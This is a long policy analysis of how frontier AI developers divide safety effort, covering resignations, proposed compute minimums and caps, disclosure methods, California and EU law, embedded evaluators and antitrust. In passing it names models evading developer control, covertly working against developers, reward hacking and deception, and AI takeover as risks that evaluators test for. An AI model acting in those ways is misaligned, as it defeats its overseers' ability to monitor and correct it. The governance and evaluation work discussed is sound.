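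The case for current users therefore depends mostly on their reliance on the company. A user who has told a chatbot about an illness, for example, has a claim on the company that a stranger lacks. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's introduction of ads in ChatGPT. Hitzig argued that users had entrusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor" (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig feared that commercial incentives would eventually override those rules.

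One reply is that a large enough future harm outweighs nearness. Suppose a team could either prevent 50 deaths among current users or lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With about 8 billion people alive, the second choice would prevent 800 deaths on average, even without counting future generations. But if the team has overestimated its effect on extinction risk by a factor of 100, that choice would prevent only eight deaths on average, and protecting users would be better. Nobody can measure such a small change in extinction risk, whereas OpenAI could at least measure how often ChatGPT gave distressed users a bad answer.

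Counting future generations greatly increases the number of people whose interests matter, but it can also justify dangerous actions. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns about utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Some of them imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. A company can avoid this conclusion by treating the duty not to cause a catastrophe as stronger than any duty to create future happiness. It could then give great weight to future harm without using future benefits to justify risking the lives of people alive today.

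### Duties that grow with the danger

Another argument begins with the decision to build a more capable model:

1. Anyone who creates a risk to others has a duty to reduce it, and the duty grows with the risk.
2. Frontier developers choose to build successors that they expect to be more dangerous than their current models.
3. Therefore, they owe more safety effort as their models become more dangerous, and much of it should go to the successors.

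There is good evidence for the second premise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried. According to an Axios report cited in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought the companies could safely release their most capable internal models. These people may overestimate the danger, but companies whose own experts hold such views can't claim to be unaware of it.

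Nolan reports that on August 28, 2026, ten days after disclosing its training pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This may have been the large training run that OpenAI had earlier put on hold.

Effort "in proportion to the risk" is harder to define. If a successor is twice as dangerous, doubling the compute for safety research may achieve little, because researchers may not know what to try. The company could then fulfil its duty only by waiting, so the argument supports delay at least as much as a larger safety budget. A company could also double safety's share of its compute and still put the public in unacceptable danger, so the remaining risk is a better standard than the amount of effort.

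David Robinson made a similar criticism of OpenAI when he resigned in autumn 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and says he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson argued in an essay for The Atlantic that this method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster.

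OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra around the same time, so it does not always learn by releasing a model first.

A reasonable defence of trial and error is that people use chatbots in ways no test anticipates, and small early failures can help a company prevent larger ones. But the lessons mostly protect people other than those harmed by the early failures. Once a model can break into well-protected networks, a single failure could also do more damage than the lesson is worth.

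### Rare knowledge and rivals' models

A duty to help with other developers' systems can't rest on having caused the danger. It needs different premises:

1. Anyone who can prevent serious harm at modest cost should do so, even if someone else caused the danger.
2. Frontier developers understand how AI systems fail better than almost anyone else.
3. Some of their safety effort would prevent more harm if they spent it on rivals' systems than on their own.
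4. Therefore, they should spend some of it on rivals' systems.

The third premise is most plausible for poorly protected models. Another hour of attacks on Anthropic's heavily tested weapons classifier might find nothing, while an hour spent on a model that nobody has tested might expose a serious flaw. The word "modest" limits the duty to actions that take little effort, such as sending a rival a warning, and excludes lending it a team for a year. Because of spillovers, companies have little financial reason to do this work, but that doesn't remove the duty.

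Critics can object that a developer isn't competent to fix a model it doesn't know. OpenAI acknowledged this limit after its joint tests with Anthropic. The limit is a reason to share methods and warnings for the other company's engineers to adapt, rather than to do nothing.

Consent is a more difficult problem. A rival may refuse help because an inspection could expose its trade secrets. It is entitled to keep a competitor out of its offices and servers, but its refusal matters less when other people are in danger. A developer can test a rival's public model within its terms of use and report a flaw without the rival's agreement, just as a neighbour can report a fire without the owner's permission.

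A company also risks paternalism when it decides what rivals' models should refuse to do. It imposes its own idea of safety on users who chose a different product, perhaps because they wanted fewer restrictions. This objection is weak against a warning, which the other developer can ignore, but much stronger against a campaign to ban open-weight models, especially if the campaigner sells access to a closed one. Even then, users' freedom has to be weighed against the safety of the people they could use the model to attack.

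### Present harms and future risks

Academic researchers have a similar dispute. People in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, while people in AI safety more often study dangers from increasingly capable systems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe this as a struggle over scarce attention and funding as well as ideas. Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind, a company whose priorities are part of the dispute.

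Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, with a cut-off of July 9, 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two researchers sorted the papers by the risks and remedies described in their titles and abstracts.

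A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measured how seriously a paper discussed the other field's positions, and "integration" measured how far it combined the concerns of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. These scores divided the papers into four groups, excluding 19 papers whose full text was not online.

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
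|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, but this is weak evidence of hostility between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, yet a paper on detecting corrupted training data would fall into this group because it had no reason to mention ethics. Only 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers rejected the other field outright.

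The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only modestly with the model (Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement.

The two fields have little contact but share many problems. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how to govern AI and how to prevent malicious use. They overlap most directly on which values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. The fields remain separate on technical defences, with none of the bridging papers dealing with robustness against attacks, compared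 with 20% of the disengaged papers.

Better evaluation is probably the most useful common ground for a developer. A test of whether a chatbot harms distressed users and a test of whether a successor has hidden goals can both fail by measuring the wrong thing, so staff who learn to validate one may do better with the other. Papers from both fields also largely agree that competition between developers undermines safety precautions.

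But a shared topic doesn't guarantee that one project will help everyone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Researchers also disagree about open models, which some see mainly as a route to misuse and others see as protection against a few companies controlling access to AI. Some problems barely overlap. For example, research on catastrophic risk won't give people the way to appeal that they need when an automated system wrongly refuses them a loan.

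Some critics go further and suspect that companies talk about extinction to distract people from plagiarism, water use and other present harms. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. Sincere warnings can still distract from other problems, and someone who wants more research on extinction may also want more on discrimination.

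### Who may decide how much risk the public carries

Even a company that divided its effort well might lack the authority to decide for everyone else. Jacob Coxon raised this objection when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

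His objection would stand even if Anthropic's plan were the safest one available, because having the best plan doesn't give a company the authority to impose it. People who bear a grave risk should have some say in whether to take it, but frontier developers expose the whole public to risk and largely decide for themselves how much effort to put into reducing it.

A defender can reply that carmakers and airlines also put people at risk, under laws that voters can change. If an elected government chooses not to restrain AI companies, it has given them a kind of permission. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that President Trump reiterated in September 2026 that he would not slow AI down. But a catastrophe would also harm people abroad who can't vote in American elections. Permission also means little if the public doesn't know what it is permitting. Benton (2026)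 warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out.

Commercial interest further weakens the companies' authority to judge how much risk is acceptable. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on scaling AI will exceed $7 trillion over five years, and investors will expect a return. A company that makes this judgment therefore often profits by accepting more risk. Companies do not always put profit first, as the costly delays of 2026 show, but we expect even an honest judge who owns shares in a company to step aside from its case. Independent evaluators could help, but Mills reports doubts about some evaluators' close ties to the industry and about the funders and investors the two groups share.

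The public wouldn't need to approve every use of a chip. Engineers are better placed than the public to decide how to isolate a model in training. But they have no special expertise in how much harm society should tolerate to present users in order to reduce a risk to future people, so the case for public involvement is stronger on that question.

#### Whether safety work excuses the building

Companies often defend building dangerous systems by arguing that less careful people would otherwise build them. Nolan reports that Marks cited commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as reasons companies keep building such systems.

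This defence works only if a company's presence lowers the total risk. Suppose the risk would be 10% without the company. The company speeds up the race, which adds three percentage points, and other developers copy its safety methods, which removes two. The total is then 11%, so the safety work helped but didn't offset the risk the company added. If the methods removed four points instead, the total would be 9%, lower than without the company. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, and the company has an interest in assuming that its safety work removes more risk than its building adds.

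Several companies can also make the same defence at once, although at most one of them can be the most responsible. A company's own contribution can still be harmful even if a competitor is willing to build. In Gan's model of a three-company race, one company could lower the probability of catastrophe by slowing down alone.

### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks safety-minded staff should leave frontier AI companies. In a letter published on October 8, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety efforts inside the companies don't slow the race enough because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that the United States must get ahead of China, or one American company ahead of another, because he believes none of them is prepared to build AI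 safely. In September, he had told the UN Security Council that the companies admit to catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that won't scheme. He writes that the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, which is about 5% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. Critics mentioned in the notes to a podcast interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, worry that his approach may arrive too late because frontier capabilities are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. The companies' faster alternative is to have models design their own successors, but Bengio thinks it absurd to rely on untrustworthy models for this.

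The effect of a resignation depends on the person's job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his departure took effort away from capability research. Robinson wrote safety reports, and Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team before leaving for METR, so their departures reduced the safety staff. If only safety staff answered Bengio's appeal, the companies might build the same models with fewer people checking them. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Fortune reported that the number of people working on AGI safety there fell from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. The company kept building, though it might have done the same if they had stayed.

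Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project. He told Mills that he didn't believe anyone could scale AI safely, and that researchers and employees involved in scaling "are doing something wrong". He wants the top companies to stop using their computing power to improve models. His criticism is compatible with safety research that doesn't help with scaling, but work such as RLHF shows how hard it can be to separate safety research from scaling. Kokotajlo still has some influence at AI companies, whose employees invite him to give talks about safety.

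People who stay reply that safety work needs access to frontier models. Bengio concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public. The experiments on carry-over also support the reply. A method that worked well on small models made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4, which someone who studied only small models would not have discovered.

But people don't always have to work at a company to get access to its systems. SecureBio, METR and Redwood all found weaknesses in OpenAI's models or systems as outsiders. Benton hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible. However, outside testers usually need the company's permission and may lose it.

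Some safety work has to be done inside an AI developer. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's constitution, and only Anthropic can decide to train Claude on it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argues, with some uncertainty, that joining Anthropic may be the best way for one person to make AI safer, and he also supports restraint on capabilities. Amodei believes that the race to the top works far better from the frontier, and he repeats this in the reply that Mowshowitz reprints. That view would justify building frontier models as well as studying them, so it needs much stronger evidence than one researcher's decision to stay does.

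Anyone weighing these arguments from inside a company also has personal reasons to find one side convincing. Bengio admits that he played down the dangers for years because he wanted to continue the work he loved. Pay is another such reason. One reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in Anthropic, since he could lose a great deal of money if further training were found to be unsafe. Carlsmith planned to live so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall, but acknowledged that some risk of distorted judgment remained.

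## Laws and proposals that would set or reveal the division

The people who divide a developer's safety effort have money and careers at stake, which is one reason to set part of the division by law. No law in force does so directly. California and the European Union require certain precautions and some disclosure, but neither sets a minimum share of staff, compute or money for safety.

### Law in force

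California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they deal with catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control.

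When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. For models used only inside the company, the framework must cover dangers such as a model getting around oversight. The company must also send summaries of its risk assessments for internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see them. After release, the main duty is to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

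SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, because a company must follow the framework it publishes. But the company largely decides what to promise, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one. The company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever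 is higher.

A developer can show that it complies by following the voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to study four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to start assessing risks before release and to monitor the model afterwards, partly by giving independent evaluators access. The Act mostly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a model that a company builds only for internal use may never come under these rules.

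| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Published framework; risk summary for each new model | Testing, risk reduction and security |
| Models used only inside the company | Part of the framework; summaries go to a state office | Largely exempt unless the company means to market the model |
| Monitoring after release | Incident reports | Incident reports; the code adds continued monitoring |
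| Other developers' systems | No duty to help | No duty to help |
| Public risks beyond the company's own models | No duty | No duty |

Both laws concentrate on a developer's own models and on severe harm. A company that stopped sharing its test tools or repairing open-source software would not break either law. SB 53 also doesn't cover a chatbot that harms one distressed user at a time, though another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An inspector could confirm that a company had met all these duties without learning what share of its compute or staff went to safety.

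### Proposals for a minimum share

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October 2023 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. On Epoch AI's figures, a third of Anthropic's research compute alone would have cost about $1.4 billion in 2025. That share is more than five times the 6% that Anthropic estimated for one week of 2026. The proposal did not specify which systems the spending should cover, so a company could have met it either entirely with work on bias in current products or entirely with research on superintelligence.

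Newer proposals mostly concern compute, and they combine a minimum for safety with limits on capability research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, sets out several options. In one, the US government would require developers to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, for example 70% to customers and 25% to "transparent" safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including capability research.

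The word "transparent" is meant to avoid arguments about what counts as safety. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions, and would not have to classify each project. A company that secretly used the compute to improve its models would have to give the improvements to its rivals, so it would have little reason to try. The rule would also make more safety research available to other developers. It is a poor fit for work that attackers could exploit, such as a search for weaknesses in a weapons classifier, and its effect would depend heavily on how broad the exceptions were.

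Lifland and colleagues also suggest letting companies automate their research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Another option is to cap the risk at each company, for example at less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). The government would let the company decide how to divide its effort and judge only the danger that remained. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best system if regulators did it well, but they warn that risk estimates are subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

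#### A quarter of compute at a set level of capability

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more modest plan. Developers would promise to devote 25% of compute to safety by the time their models reached 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI outperforms top human experts at about 210, so the commitment would take full effect only shortly before then. ptd admits that this is "obviously, not enough", but thinks companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

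ptd took the 25% from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The choice of 205 rests on a comparison of disasters. Chernobyl caused about $700 billion in damage, while the most damaging AI attack so far, arguably the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, caused about $3 billion to $6 billion. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. The 36 points between 169 and 205 would then make AI about 150 times as dangerous, which would bring the damage from a comparable attack to between $440 billion and $880 billion.

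The comparison with nuclear power is weak at almost every step. A plant's capital cost is what its owner spends on building it, whereas a developer uses compute continuously. Nuclear engineers know fairly well what a containment building or a backup cooling system does, and the 20% to 30% is roughly what it cost to meet known requirements, but nobody knows what 25% of a developer's compute would achieve. Chernobyl's reactor also lacked the full containment structure of most modern plants, so the damage and spending figures come from plants built to different safety standards. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. The trigger is the useful part of the proposal, because a company could agree now to a burden that starts only when its models become more capable, and outsiders could check the score.

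### Disclosing how companies use compute

Nobody can enforce a minimum share without knowing how a company uses its chips. Dean and Larsen published a method for finding out on November 17, 2026. It has four steps:

1. Logging. The company records every job that runs on its chips and how many chip-hours it used. For a research job, the record also shows who owns it, which code and data it used, and which further jobs or AI agents it started. For a customer's request, it shows the model and whether the conversation later feeds into training.
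2. Classification. The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capability research, including mixed work, and other uses. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. Publication. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 of the research projects that it did not count as capability research. It picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.
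4. Audit. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The table gives their invented example and the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Example | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customers' conversations later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
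| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would get 32 of the 46 percentage points of compute that the company moves, while classifiers and other research would get seven each. The plan therefore mainly limits capability research and adds less to safety research. In Gan's model, extra safety compute could come from customers' share, but in Dean and Larsen's example customers gain compute too. In their introduction to the plan, Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting system.

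The published split would show part of the division of safety effort among current, successor and other developers' systems. Classifiers mostly protect current systems, and the descriptions of sampled projects would give some idea of how much other research concerns successors. The split would not show staff time or the value of a free tool to other developers.

#### How a company could relabel work

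A company could describe a capability experiment as safety research. In the example, moving four percentage points this way would reduce the reported share for capability research from 64% to 60% but double the share for other research. A company could also use compute that the disclosure doesn't cover, for instance by paying another firm to run the experiments. Neither requires the company's leaders to lie, since staff under pressure to meet a target may classify doubtful cases generously.

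Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of six percentage points would hardly matter when checking whether capability research had fallen from 64% to 19%, but it is larger than the 4% for other research in the example. The method is therefore better suited to enforcing a cap on capability research than a minimum for safety.

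They want companies to put the figures first in their SB 53 frameworks and later in financial disclosures or another document where false statements bring real liability. That liability would also give chief executives a reason to check the numbers.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs verified information about compute allocation, including plans that never mention compute. If a regulator forbids training runs above a certain size, for example, someone has to check that no hidden data centre is running one. Lifland also warns against delaying only training runs, because researchers would continue to find better algorithms and capability could jump when training resumed. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model may have this weakness, because the company continued smaller-scale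 research.

### A bill that would cap research compute

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced in December 2026, would write several of these ideas into law. From April 2027, it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers could use for frontier research and development. It would also make them wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could set a minimum amount of compute for safety. Developers would have to publish reports on how they divide their compute and on how much AI speeds up their staff.

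Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but their paper, *Analyzing SB 27*, describes serious gaps. The cap and the waiting period apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and better algorithms may soon let companies do much of their research with models below that threshold. Each developer could choose how to measure its own compute. A start-up could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach the developer. Independent checks of the compute reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, California would depend on the companies' own figures, which would have the same problems of definition as Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages.

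### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps towards slowing frontier AI development. Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come strictly in that order. Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

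Two months later, Amodei listed five elements that he thinks US legislation should contain:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The speed limits would require companies to accept delay, and he does not list a minimum share for safety. A developer that has to wait before using a new model for research can spend the time testing that model, but the waiting period alone wouldn't make the developer hire more safety researchers.

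Amodei also opposes using federal law to override most state AI safety laws, and says companies that comply should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but is less convinced by the idea that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that idea is wrong, companies could follow all five principles and still build something they can't control.

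### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's first step has progressed the furthest. An embedded evaluator can look at a company's internal records, so it could learn how the company divides its effort even if no law required the company to publish this. The contract determines whether the public learns anything.

#### Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow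 categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it still has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants its contract renewed.

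METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such access can and can't reveal. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes figures on training compute in each domain, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. The report discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

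That is a legitimate safety reason, because details of how to speed up AI research would help less careful companies too. A company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it did not fully agree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Readers got an independent judgment but little of the evidence behind it. A percentage for safety compute would be much less useful to a competitor than details of training methods, so Anthropic would have a weaker case for redacting it.

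#### OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. That month, the company published four priorities and seven principles for such work, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot.

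| Evaluator | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

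All four assignments concern alignment or monitoring, largely in models that OpenAI is still training or using internally. None covers how OpenAI divides its compute or staff, so the pilot could succeed without answering that question.

Apollo Research's evaluators will have less freedom at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

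*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access during the six-week pilot is not comparable to an employee's and that Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which will cover the compute and equipment. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

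Several safety researchers told NPR or wrote publicly that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

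The restriction on conversations could keep an evaluator from learning how effort is divided. People familiar with the Superalignment team told journalists about its refused requests for compute, which an official budget would not have shown. An evaluator who can speak only to approved staff might never hear about such refusals.

### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to slow down together could violate US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court might treat a joint limit on capability research as an agreement not to compete on product quality. A company that slows down on its own makes no such agreement. Companies that follow the same government rule also face much less antitrust risk, which is one advantage of a legal cap over a private one.

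On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers would have to prove the agreement, and publicly supporting a policy is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers wary of meetings with competitors.

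Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They can both be right, because they may mean different kinds of work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a waiver, and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings under their own legal arrangements. A shared schedule for training larger models would carry much more antitrust risk.

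Most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Regulators could, for example, confirm that companies may share test results and safety methods, and explain when a common safety standard would illegally limit competition. Such guidance would make it easier for a developer to spend safety effort on its rivals' systems. It would help less with a joint cap on capability research, which restricts competition far more directly and would probably still need legislation.
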